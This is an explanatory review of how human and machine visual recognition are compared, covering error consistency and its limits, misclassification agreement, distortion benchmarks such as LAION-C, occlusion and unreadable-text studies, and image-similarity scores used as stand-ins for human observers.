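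Suppose a person and a model both get 75 of 100 pictures right. They may fail on the same 25 pictures or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to tell such cases apart. It requires both observers to label the same pictures, and only whether each answer is right or wrong enters the calculation. Here are the counts for one possible outcome:

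| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 65 | 10 |
| Person wrong | 10 | 15 |

The observed agreement, p_obs, is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong. Here it is 65 + 15 out of 100, or 0.80. Much of that would arise even if the two had nothing in common, because two observers who are usually right will usually be right together. For unrelated observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

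p_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

With both at 75%, that is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625. Error consistency is the agreement beyond this figure, as a share of the most that there could be:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

So κ = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47. A κ of 1 means the two observers succeed and fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance. A negative κ means one tends to succeed where the other fails. This κ is Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to measure agreement between two raters.

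A difference in accuracy limits how high κ can go. Suppose a person is right on 50% of the pictures and a model on 90%. Their agreement is highest if the model is right wherever the person is. Both are then right on 50% of the pictures and wrong on 10%, so they agree on 60%. The expected agreement is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, so κ cannot exceed (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.20. In general, p_obs is at most 1 − |p₁ − p₂|.

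This limit affects some often-cited results. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, and counted the shape as the right answer. The average κ was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. But people were right on 77.5% of the pictures on average, and ResNet-50 on 18%. With accuracies that far apart, the network's κ could not have been higher than about 0.12, whichever pictures it got right. The low κ therefore mostly reflects how rarely the network chose the shape.

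If one observer is always right, κ is 0 whatever the other does. If both are always right, κ is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using pictures on which neither observer is perfect or at chance level. They also advise showing the pictures to each person in a different random order. If everyone saw the same pictures last, fatigue alone could make their errors agree.

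Each distortion level needs its own κ. Suppose two observers are both right on 95% of 500 mildly distorted pictures and on 15% of 500 badly distorted ones, and that their errors are unrelated within each group. κ is then about 0 in each group. Pooling all 1,000 pictures gives an observed agreement of 0.825 and an expected agreement of 0.505, so the pooled κ is 0.65, but only because both observers make more errors on the badly distorted pictures.

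Even a high κ at a single level doesn't prove that two observers recognise objects in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the analogy of two sorting algorithms that put a list in the same order by different steps. Similar errors are necessary but not sufficient to claim that two observers use the same strategy.

### κ as a rate of copying, and how uncertain it is

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. It describes an imaginary case in which a model copies a person's result, right or wrong, on a share c of the pictures, and is right or wrong independently of the person on the rest. If both have the same accuracy, κ equals c. The κ of 0.47 above is what would result if the model copied the person on 47% of the pictures.

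If the accuracies differ, κ equals c multiplied by a factor f. For right and wrong answers, with p_h as the person's accuracy, it comes to

f = 2p_h(1 − p_h) / (1 − p_exp)

If the person is right on 75% of the pictures and the model on 60%, f is 0.375 / 0.45, or 0.83, so a κ of 0.30 corresponds to copying on 36% of the pictures. If the person is right on half the pictures, f is 1 and κ equals the copying rate, whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing pictures that people get right about half the time.

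That makes κ easier to interpret, but unequal accuracies still limit it. A model that too often copies a person who is 50% accurate cannot reach 90% accuracy, because it also copies the person's errors. The highest possible copying rate is 20%, the same limit as before. A more accurate model can therefore still score lower on κ merely because it is more accurate.

Klein and colleagues also provide the confidence intervals that earlier studies of error consistency often left out. Their bootstrap resamples the trials, keeping the two observers' results for each picture together, and recalculates κ each time. With 400 trials and a true κ of 0.5, they found the 95% interval is still about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the difference between human–human and human–model agreement in the 2021 data from Geirhos and colleagues.

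The intervals are even wider when accuracy is close to chance or to 100%. In small samples at these accuracies, κ also tends to come out too low, because in some resamples one observer gets everything right or everything wrong, which gives a κ of 0.

As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. If the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, 1,000 trials make it about 0.13 wide. Aiming for 75% keeps participants motivated, but it conflicts somewhat with the advice that people should be right half the time, which makes κ easier to interpret. An experimenter can choose 75% and divide κ by f.

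For their main test, Klein and colleagues reanalysed 52 models from the 2021 data, which cover 17 kinds of distortion. Typically four to six people had labelled the pictures for each kind, with 160 to 640 pictures per condition. A model's overall benchmark score is averaged over the people in each condition, then over the conditions of each distortion, and finally over the distortions. Klein and colleagues repeated this calculation for 10,000 bootstrap samples. People still agreed with each other more than any model agreed with them, but every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

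They also compared the original ranking with the ranking from each bootstrap sample, and the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.88. τ is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so 94% keep their order (the paper gives 88%) and 6% swap. The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 pairs swap in a typical resample. The broad order is fairly stable, but a difference of a few places means little.

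Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks by how closely they resemble the brain, uses the same human data. Klein and colleagues estimated intervals for the 30 Brain-Score models with the highest error consistency. A CLIP-trained transformer ranked first, but they found that any of the other nine models in the top ten could rank second. They did not have the models' individual answers, so they assumed an accuracy for each model, which makes these intervals rougher.

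In the reanalysis, checking whether intervals overlap can miss real differences between models that labelled the same pictures, because an unusual selection of pictures affects all of them. Bootstrapping the difference between two models directly might separate some that appear tied. However, the intervals may also understate the uncertainty, because the bootstrap resamples trials but not people and so doesn't show how much the results would change with another small group of observers.

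In the 2021 data, two people usually have more similar accuracies than a person and a model do. That alone allows a higher κ between people, so the remaining difference between people and models also needs careful interpretation.

### Agreement on the wrong label

Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one mistakes bears for cats and the other mistakes bears for books. Error consistency can't distinguish them, because both answers are simply wrong. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, therefore proposed misclassification agreement. They compare it to marking a multiple-choice exam, where two students who keep choosing the same wrong option may share a misunderstanding. The calculation goes as follows:

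1. Keep only the pictures that both observers got wrong.
2. Find the share on which they chose the same wrong label, p̃_obs.
3. For each label, multiply the share of these pictures to which the first observer gave it by the share to which the second did. The sum over all labels is the agreement expected by chance, p̃_exp.
4. Calculate (p̃_obs − p̃_exp) / (1 − p̃_exp), as for κ.

Suppose a person and a model both fail on 60 pictures and choose the same wrong label on 24 of them, so p̃_obs is 0.40. If each spreads its errors evenly over ten labels, p̃_exp is 0.10 and misclassification agreement is 0.33. But if the person answers "dog" on 50% of these pictures, "cat" on 30% and "bird" on 20%, and the model gives those answers on 40%, 40% and 20%, p̃_exp is 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.36. Misclassification agreement is then only 0.06, because most of the matches could occur just because both often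 answer "dog" or "cat".

Misclassification agreement needs a long list of labels. With only two, observers who are both wrong about a picture must have chosen the same label, and if the two labels are equally common among these pictures, the score is always 1 and therefore meaningless. With three equally common labels, observers who guess at random match on half of their joint errors, but the formula sets chance agreement at a third, so they score 0.25 instead of 0. With 16 labels, their score falls below 0.01. "Cannot tell" answers count as errors for κ, but they must be left out of misclassification agreement because they contain no label to compare.

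It also needs plenty of joint errors. Two observers who are each right on 95% of 1,000 pictures, with unrelated errors, will both be wrong on only two or three. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues found many pairs of observers with high κ and low misclassification agreement, or the reverse. The first pattern mostly came from badly distorted pictures, where both observers fail on most pictures. The second mostly occurred when accuracy was high. They advise caution in interpreting either measure alone.

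In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), human observers agreed strongly on which of the more severely faded, low-contrast pictures they could recognise, but chose different wrong labels for the others. Fading apparently hides the object without suggesting another. With one of the mildly scrambled sets, people agreed less about which pictures were hard, but often chose the same wrong label when they failed.

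### The human–human ceiling

People don't all fail on the same pictures, so a κ of 1 between a model and a person is an unreasonable target. A realistic target is the human–human ceiling, which is the average κ across all pairs of people who labelled the same pictures. The experimenter divides the average κ between the model and those people by this ceiling. If two people typically reach 0.40 and the model reaches 0.20 with a person, the ratio is 0.5. The same method works for misclassification agreement.

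"Ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a model can exceed it. Suppose two people each follow a shared pattern of successes and failures on 60% of the pictures, and on the rest their successes and failures are independent, with the same accuracy. Both follow the pattern on only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the pictures, so their κ is 0.36. A model that followed the pattern perfectly would have a κ of 0.60 with each of them. A ratio of 1 therefore means that the model agrees with people as well as another person would, but a model could still predict them better.

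The ceiling is also an uncertain estimate. Four observers form only six pairs, and each observer belongs to three, so one unusual observer can affect half the values.

Conditions in which people perform at chance should be left out of any average of agreement. When people guess, they get pictures right at random, so the expected κ is 0 between two people and between a person and any model, even a perfect model of human vision. Including these conditions pulls every model's average agreement towards zero. Dividing by the ceiling makes the problem worse, because the ceiling is also close to zero. If chance variation produces a κ of 0.01 between people and 0.03 between people and a model, the ratio is 3. The accuracies from these conditions still belong on the psychometric curve, because they show where human recognition ends.

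Xu and colleagues excluded the 11 of their 65 conditions in which human accuracy was not significantly above chance. This test is a minimum requirement, because with 16 labels and 640 answers, 9% accuracy passes easily even though most of the answers are still guesses. A stricter test would also require people to agree with each other detectably more than expected by chance.

The rule for excluding conditions should depend only on human results. Klein and colleagues considered excluding conditions in which a model's accuracy is too far from human accuracy, but each model would then be scored on its own set of conditions, and the models' scores would no longer be comparable.

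### A common scale of difficulty

A blur width and a contrast setting have no common unit, so *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* measures difficulty by human accuracy instead. The study uses 14 sets of pictures from the 2021 data, with four people in each of the 65 conditions and 28 human accuracies on undistorted pictures as the reference. Xu and colleagues first convert every accuracy a to its logit, ln(a/(1 − a)), because accuracies near 100% bunch up against the limit and logits don't. The difficulty of a condition is then Glass's Δ, the change in the average logit divided by the standard deviation in the reference group:

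Δ = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / (standard deviation without)

The reference logits average 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A condition in which all four people score 70% has a logit of 0.85 and a Δ of −4.6. An accuracy of 50% gives a Δ of −7.6, and chance level gives −17.3. Since the reference values are the same for every condition, Δ puts conditions in the same order as their average logits do. Its advantage is that it can be used to identify, for example, a blur and a high-pass filter that are equally hard for people, although they look nothing alike.

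Xu and colleagues then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the Δ values, and two statistical criteria both favoured four groups:

| Group | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reference | About as high as on undistorted pictures |
| Near (mild distortion) | Moderately lower |
| Far (severe distortion) | Much lower, but above chance |
| Extreme | At chance level |

The far group is the least compact, probably because few conditions fall in that range. The boundaries depend partly on which levels the original experimenters chose, so another dataset could produce different boundaries.

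The difficulty groups seem to reflect something about how people fail. Xu and colleagues compared which categories people typically confused, a measure that also works across different pictures. These confusions were clearly more similar between conditions in the same difficulty group than between conditions in different groups (a standardised difference of 0.60). Sharing a distortion type made much less difference (0.16). Some of the similarity among mild conditions may be due to chance, since people make few errors there.

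They then ranked 31 models by how closely they agreed with people. For each kind of distortion, they used one representative condition from the near group and one from the far group. The score is the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement, divided by the same measure between people. Under mild distortion, vision-language models and convolutional networks ranked above vision transformers trained only on labelled images. Under severe distortion, vision-language models and those transformers ranked above convolutional networks, a reversal that an average over both groups would have hidden. In both groups, every model fell well short of the agreement between people.

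Xu and colleagues compare whole families of models, so their result is consistent with the finding that neighbouring models are hard to separate. But their statistical test treats the 13 convolutional networks as separate pieces of evidence, although 12 of them are variants of three designs. The test also doesn't account for having only four people per condition. The evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than it appears from the reported p-values, which are all below 0.01.

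Accuracy may also explain part of the reversal, because the difficulty scale equalises how hard the conditions are for people but not for models. If people are right half the time and a network is at the chance level of 6.25%, κ between them cannot exceed 0.125. Under severe blur and noise, the κ of convolutional networks was close to zero, as one would expect if they recognised almost nothing. Reporting each model's accuracy and highest possible κ next to the ratio would show whether a network fails on different pictures from people or on nearly all of them.

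## What comparisons of people and models have found

Studies in 2017 and 2018 found that people recognized blurred and noisy pictures much better than neural networks did. Dodge and Karam found in 2017 that people still did better at the strongest levels of distortion, even after the networks had been trained on such pictures. In the Tübingen experiments of 2018, people did better on most of the twelve distortions tested. The networks in both studies were convolutional and were trained mainly on labelled photographs from ImageNet.

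By 2021 most of that lead had gone. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets had graded distortions such as blur or noise, and five had a single fixed change, such as turning every object into a silhouette. The best models were more accurate than people on most sets. The amount of training data had the largest effect. A vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures beat the human average over all 17 sets, and convolutional networks trained on up to 940 million did better than a small transformer trained on one million.

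Training against adversarial examples makes a network harder to fool with small calculated changes, but the more of this training a network had, the worse it coped with random distortions. Just rotating the picture by 90 degrees lowered accuracy by 50%.

People still had an advantage under heavy blur, as Xu and colleagues found. The models' lead elsewhere was open to doubt because people saw each picture for only 200 ms and some models may have been trained on blurry and noisy images. Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) confirmed in *Better Models Through Worse Images* that such training helped two older networks.

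### LAION-C

The 2025 *LAION-C* experiment at least partly addresses both objections. Its six distortions are artificial and rare on the web, and people had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture.

Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a laboratory task much like the Tübingen one, with 16 icons to choose from. Each student labelled 600 pictures, 300 for each of two distortions, spread over five levels. Together they gave 11,400 answers, about 380 for each of the 30 conditions, with about six people per distortion. The warm-up used other distortions so that students could not practise on the tested ones. The study also tested 58 vision models and two chatbots from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The chatbots labelled a sample of 48,000 of the 131,040 pictures in the full set.

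Mosaic, Vertical Lines and Stickers were described earlier. Glitched shifts blocks of the picture sideways and misaligns its colours. Geometric Shapes scatters up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars over the picture, hiding 93% of the object at the strongest level. Luminance Checkerboard makes the squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five levels. "Best model" means the best of the 16 vision models for which Li and colleagues give detailed results.

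| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |

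The best model beat the best person on four distortions and nearly tied on Glitched. People did better than every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines, although the best model did better on that distortion on average.

Comparing the best model with the best person favours the models, because there were 58 models and only about six people for each distortion. Luck offsets this advantage slightly, because each person labelled only 300 pictures per distortion. If six people all had a true accuracy of 50%, the highest of their scores would be nearly 4 points too high on average. The models labelled thousands of pictures, so luck hardly affects their scores.

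A fairer comparison is between the average person and one model chosen without looking at the distorted pictures. EVA-02, a vision transformer that learned partly by filling in hidden parts of pictures, is an obvious choice because it has the highest accuracy of the 16 models on undistorted ImageNet pictures. It averages 66.8% over the six distortions, about 20 points above the average person's 47.0%, even though Li and colleagues picked these distortions partly for being hard for models. It leads on all six, by 3 points on Mosaic (too little to rely on with six people), 7 on Glitched, and more than 40 on Luminance Checkerboard and Geometric Shapes.

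It is less clear why models do so well when something covers the object. Li and colleagues suggest that training on pictures with hidden parts may help, but their results are mixed. BEiT v2, another transformer trained that way, scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes, far below the average person. Li and colleagues also suspect that models use the visible background, which could explain part of the models' lead on Stickers.

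### How much information the distorted pictures still contain

To find out how much usable information remains in such pictures, Li and colleagues applied their six distortions to pictures from ImageNet's training set and fine-tuned a large vision transformer on more than 336,000 of the distorted pictures. They then tested it on *LAION-C*, which uses different photographs.

| Distortion | Before training | After training |
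|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Undistorted pictures | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Roughly four in five Mosaic pictures contain enough information to pick the right one of 16 categories, although the best person got only 58% right. That information need not be about the object. Li and colleagues think the model probably learned to use features that people would not, and the background may be one of them. People had no comparable training, so the test does not rule out that they could learn to do the same.

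A CLIP-trained transformer scored 98.6% on Luminance Checkerboard without special training, higher than the specially trained model's 97.8%. Li and colleagues treat the accuracies after special training as an upper bound that no normal model should reach, but these accuracies are better understood as a minimum for how much information the pictures contain, because a different model or longer training might extract more.

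### Whether the models fail as people do

*LAION-C* reports an error consistency between models and people of 0 to 0.4 in its main text, but 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

That may be right, but the experiment is poorly suited to showing it. Only one person labelled each picture, so the experiment did not measure how well two people agree, and 0.4 cannot be compared with that ceiling. Differences in accuracy between people and models also keep κ low. On Luminance Checkerboard, the average person scored 53.1% and the best model 98.6%, so κ could not exceed 0.03 whichever pictures the model got wrong.

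In the 2021 data, which are better evidence, people agreed with each other more than with any model. Geirhos and colleagues also found that most models tended to make the same errors as each other, even when they had been trained very differently.

### Objects seen through small openings

Models also outperformed people in another experiment with covered objects. In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) hid parts of photographs with a mask of randomly placed circles, leaving between 7% and 100% of the picture visible. Online, 27 people each labelled 896 pictures, seeing each one for 200 ms and then choosing from 16 categories. The researchers gave the same pictures to 24 models.

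Several models, most of them trained on images together with text, scored above the human average on the covered pictures. Networks trained on fewer images, without text, did much worse and often classified the covered pictures as "clock" or "bottle", apparently because of the circles in the mask.

Tousi and colleagues suggest that language helps models infer the hidden parts of an image, but their evidence is weak. All 24 models had trained on ImageNet's labels and were tested as ordinary classifiers, so none processed text during the test. One model trained on more than 100 million pictures without text also beat people. The quantity and variety of training pictures could explain much of the difference.

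Tousi and colleagues acknowledge that the short display may have lowered people's scores. It probably doesn't explain all of the models' lead, because models also outperformed people on the two *LAION-C* distortions that cover the object, where people had 2.5 seconds.

Even the accurate models made somewhat different errors from people. No model agreed with people about which categories were hard as well as people agreed with each other. The two best models reached about half the human–human level of agreement on which categories were confused with each other. These two models sometimes mistook dogs for bears or trucks for cars, as people did.

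### Writing that people can read and models cannot

People read some kinds of altered writing far better than models do. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut the characters of 100 four-character Chinese idioms in half and joined halves of different characters. They also overlaid the two halves of 100 eight-letter English words, one in red and one in green, so that the "hard" and "ware" of "hardware", for example, occupied the same space.

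Ten native readers got everything right. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the idioms, with 5.2% completely correct, and GPT-5 did best on the English words, with about 20%. Both scores came from prompts that explained how the images were made. The best models trailed the readers by about 95 percentage points on the idioms and 80 on the English words.

Counting only perfect answers is a strict test. A model that read each letter correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get just 17% of eight-letter words right. But strict scoring can't explain the models' failure on the idioms. Zhang and colleagues also scored how similar each answer was to the correct idiom, and the average was below 16% for all but one model, which reached 24%.

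Newer models have a similar weakness, though the evidence comes from different images. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 300 images made with a font that draws one message in sharp outlines and another in soft shading in the same place. Ten people each read a share of the images.

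| Image size | Message | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, the models failed to read the shaded message even when prompted to ignore the sharp outlines. Shrinking the image removed the outlines, and the models then read the shading about as well as people. A program that shrank the image first would remove a gap of about 95 points without changing the model.

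The font's designer made it to mislead models, so the experiment shows a weakness but not how often it matters for ordinary text. İncidelen and colleagues suggest that watermarks and stamps on documents could cause similar problems, but they have not yet tested this.

### Easy questions that models still get wrong

Models also make mistakes on undistorted pictures. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 questions that require searching the whole picture carefully, for example to count separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six chatbots, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

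In *HumanSightBench*, from November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored highest among the models. It answered 65.6% of 2,876 questions correctly in at least one of three attempts, but only 27.5% of the counting questions. Its overall score is about 34 points below the human score, partly because of how the questions were selected. Three people had to answer a question correctly before it could enter the benchmark, which fixes human accuracy at 100%, and the developers then removed questions that models had mastered. The 34-point gap is therefore not an estimate of the difference between people and models on everyday visual questions in general.

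*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published a few days later, reports much higher scores. Its 544 questions, some with pictures, are meant to be easy for people. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

This benchmark is also skewed towards questions that models find hard, but less strongly. Five models each tried every original question four times, and at least one of the 20 answers had to be wrong for the question to qualify.

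Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The best models got 2% to 4% of answers wrong, so if the same share holds for them, visual errors make up only about 1.5% to 3% of all their answers.

When Kelly and colleagues required models to answer consistently correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the top five averaged 85.8%. Part of the drop from single-attempt accuracy comes from requiring several correct answers at once. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time. The lower figure matters to anyone who needs every answer to be correct, but it shouldn't be compared with human accuracy measured on single attempts.

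### Why the results are compatible

A model can outperform people on one task and do far worse than them on another. GPT-4o beat the average person by 27 points on Luminance Checkerboard, yet it read at most 0.7% of the Chinese idioms that every human reader recognised. The first task requires recognising things such as a dog under uneven lighting, while the second requires separating two characters that share a space, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

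Whether people or models are better at recognising the same distorted pictures can depend on which model is tested. On Glitched, ResNet-50 was 50 points behind the average person, while EVA-02 was 7 points ahead. A claim that models are worse than people at this task is incomplete if the models aren't named.

Results also depend on what observers are asked. *DistortBench* (2026) asks them to name the distortion instead of the object, and a person may easily see a dog through noise without being able to say which kind of noise it is. The best model scored 61.9%, above the average person (60.2%) but below the majority vote of three people (65.7%). In the 256-picture human test, people always identified Gaussian blur but recognised white noise in only 6 of 16 cases.

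An experimenter should compare a new result with earlier work that used a similar distortion, task and type of model. If ResNet-50 trails people by 40 points under strong noise, the gap is close to the one found for VGG-16 in 2017. The same gap would be more surprising for a recent vision transformer trained on web pictures, and it would be sensible to check the image resizing and label conversion before attributing it to the model's visual processing. If such a transformer led people by 20 points on artificial distortions, EVA-02 would be a precedent.

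## Models used in place of human observers

Human answers can be too slow and expensive to collect for large sets of pictures. The *LAION-C* experiment by Li and colleagues allowed 4.5 seconds per picture, including the answer. At that pace, collecting one human answer for each of the 131,040 pictures in the full set would take about 164 hours without breaks. A model can also run where people can't, for example inside a program that generates thousands of images and keeps those with the best scores. Some researchers also cannot recruit enough people. Borji used stand-ins for human observers because he could not collect answers from a large online crowd.

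### Naming the object, noticing the change and liking the picture

A model used in place of human observers has to perform the same task as the people it replaces. Researchers may want to know whether people can name the object, whether they would notice that someone altered the picture, or whether they think the picture looks good. These judgments can differ for the same picture. Fazlija and colleagues told their participants to count greyscale photographs as modified, but anyone can still name the dog in a greyscale photograph, and many people would like the picture.

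Calculating the human–model gap requires human accuracy, which is measured by asking people to name the object in an altered picture, not by asking whether they can tell the picture from its original. If people can't tell the two apart side by side, they should be able to name the object equally well in both. But people who do notice a change may still recognise the object.

| Stand-in | What it measures |
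|---|---|
| Pixel distance | How much the pixel values changed |
| Image-similarity score | How closely the picture resembles its original |
| Second classifier | Whether the distortion's effect carries over to another network |
| Classifier trained on edges | Whether the remaining outlines are enough for a network |
| CLIP | Which of the listed texts fits the picture best |
| Chatbot | Whatever the prompt asks about, such as alteration or quality |

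### What people noticed in SCOOTER

*SCOOTER* examines whether people notice that an image has been altered. Fazlija and colleagues started with 2,966 ImageNet photographs and six attacks that make a network mislabel a picture, with no fixed limit on how much each pixel may change. SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) recolour the photograph. DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA repaint it with a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use.

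The study used 34,600 ratings from 346 people, recruited online, who had passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each person rated 50 original and 50 altered pictures, one at a time, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). All the altered pictures shown to one person were made with the same attack.

An attack passed if its pictures' average score was within 0.2 points of the originals' average. Fazlija and colleagues checked this with an equivalence test, which assumes a difference of more than 0.2 points until the data rule it out. An ordinary significance test can't establish that the averages are this close, because it may miss a difference when there is too little data.

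All six attacks failed the equivalence test. The original pictures scored between 1.11 points (AdvPP) and 2.72 points (NCF) higher than the altered ones. Failing the test doesn't by itself prove a difference, but even the smallest gap is more than five times the permitted margin. A seventh attack, designed to fool many networks at once, also failed in a further study with 50 people.

The participants knew they were looking for modified pictures, so casual viewers would probably notice less. The attacks also targeted a network trained to resist small changes, which may have required larger changes to the pictures. The participants did not have to name the objects, so the ratings don't measure whether the altered pictures kept their correct labels. ACA's pictures may not have, because ACA produces an entirely new picture that only vaguely resembles the original.

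### Scores that compare two pictures

Pixel distance is the cheapest stand-in. Papers often report it as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

MSE is the average squared change per pixel value, and a higher PSNR means a smaller change. Borji's most altered pictures have a PSNR of about 10.8. Their matched-noise controls have the same PSNR, apart from the effect of clipping, because PSNR depends only on the size of the change. PSNR therefore can't show whether people recognise the altered pictures better or worse than the controls.

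The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two pictures by their brightness, contrast and pattern:

SSIM(x, y) = (2μ_x μ_y + c₁)(2σ_xy + c₂) / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + c₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + c₂)]

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance and σ_xy the covariance of the two patches. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1, and the final score is the average over all patches. A photographic negative inverts the brightness of every pixel, so its covariance with the original is −σ². If a patch has an average brightness of 0.5, its SSIM with its own negative is close to −1, about the lowest possible score, but people can usually still name the object in a negative.

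LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes two images through a neural network and adds up the weighted differences between the network's responses at several layers. Its developers set the weights using human judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like an original, so the human data concern resemblance rather than recognition.

All these scores require the original picture, which a person in a recognition test never sees. They measure how much of the picture has changed, which can be a poor guide to whether what remains is enough to identify the object. For example, painting the background grey may change most of a picture of a dog without altering the dog. Covering a small bird in a large landscape removes the object but changes few pixels.

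Similarity scores also did poorly at predicting whether people notice a change. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of them with the human ratings of each picture. TOPIQ, a newer score based on a neural network, did best overall, but its rank correlation with the ratings ranged from 0.46 for SemanticAdv to −0.06 for cAdv. Noise in the ratings probably explains part of this, since the average NCF picture had fewer than two ratings. But AdvPP pictures had about ten ratings each, and the best correlation for them was still only 0.10.

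Researchers also use scores that compare whole collections of pictures. When Fazlija and colleagues combined several of these with TOPIQ, NCF came first, although people found its changes the most obvious. AdvPP and ACA, which had the smallest gaps in the human ratings, came last. The number of pictures may have contributed to this reversal, because a small collection usually matches the full set of originals less well, however natural its pictures look. NCF succeeded on about 2,700 photographs and AdvPP on only 241.

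### The CAPTCHA mask study

Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Through the Mask*, used scores like these to support a claim about human recognition. They overlaid photographs with geometric patterns modelled on those in a commercial CAPTCHA, and tested several leading or widely used image-recognition models of the time. Strong patterns reduced every model's accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, and some models' accuracy by over 80. Jabary and colleagues concluded that machines had not yet caught up with humans.

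Jabary and colleagues calculated a quality score instead of having people label the pictures. The score is a weighted average of SSIM (35%), PSNR (25%), LPIPS (25%) and the cosine similarity between the two pictures (15%). The researchers chose the weights themselves, and nothing links a given score to a level of human accuracy. People might recognise nearly every picture that scores 0.4, or only half of them.

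The score also fell as the models' accuracy fell, which is what would happen if the patterns hid the objects from people too. Similar scores had helped to select the patterns, so any mismatch between the scores and human vision affected both the choice of images and their evaluation.

Jabary and colleagues called for a detailed human evaluation. A rough check would have needed only about 20 independent human judgements, which are enough to tell an accuracy of 90% from one of 50%. People may well have been much more accurate than the models, since regular patterns are often easy to ignore, but the study didn't measure human accuracy. Its models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about current models.

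### Classifiers and CLIP as observers

A classifier at least names the object, so its accuracy is in the same units as a human observer's. Borji's "generic recognizer" is a second network that he trained separately and did not use to calculate the alterations, so its accuracy partly reflects whether an alteration's effect carries over between networks.

*SCOOTER* allows a partial test of this kind of substitute for human observers. Fazlija and colleagues ran four further networks on the altered pictures and counted how many of them each picture fooled. Within each attack, the rank correlation between this count and the human ratings was between −0.16 and 0.08, so the count was almost no help in predicting whether people thought a picture looked real.

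The averages for whole attacks show the same mismatch. People gave SemanticAdv and ACA similar ratings, −1.06 and −1.16, but a standard ResNet-50 labelled 95% of the SemanticAdv pictures correctly and only 27% of the ACA pictures. ACA's repainting may have removed some of the objects, so ResNet-50's answers on those pictures may not be mistakes. Checking this would require asking people to name what they see.

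Borji's other classifier, the "shape recognizer", learned from edge maps. A Canny edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply and discards the rest, leaving something like a line drawing. The reason for using such a classifier is that people rely on shape more than ordinary convolutional networks do. But people also use colour, texture and shading, which an edge map leaves out. Noise is a further problem because the detector can mark it as edges. The classifier may then fail on a drawing full of false lines, while a person looking at the original noisy picture still sees the outline. Its accuracy measures how well one network classifies images from one program's edges, which are only part of what people mean by shape.

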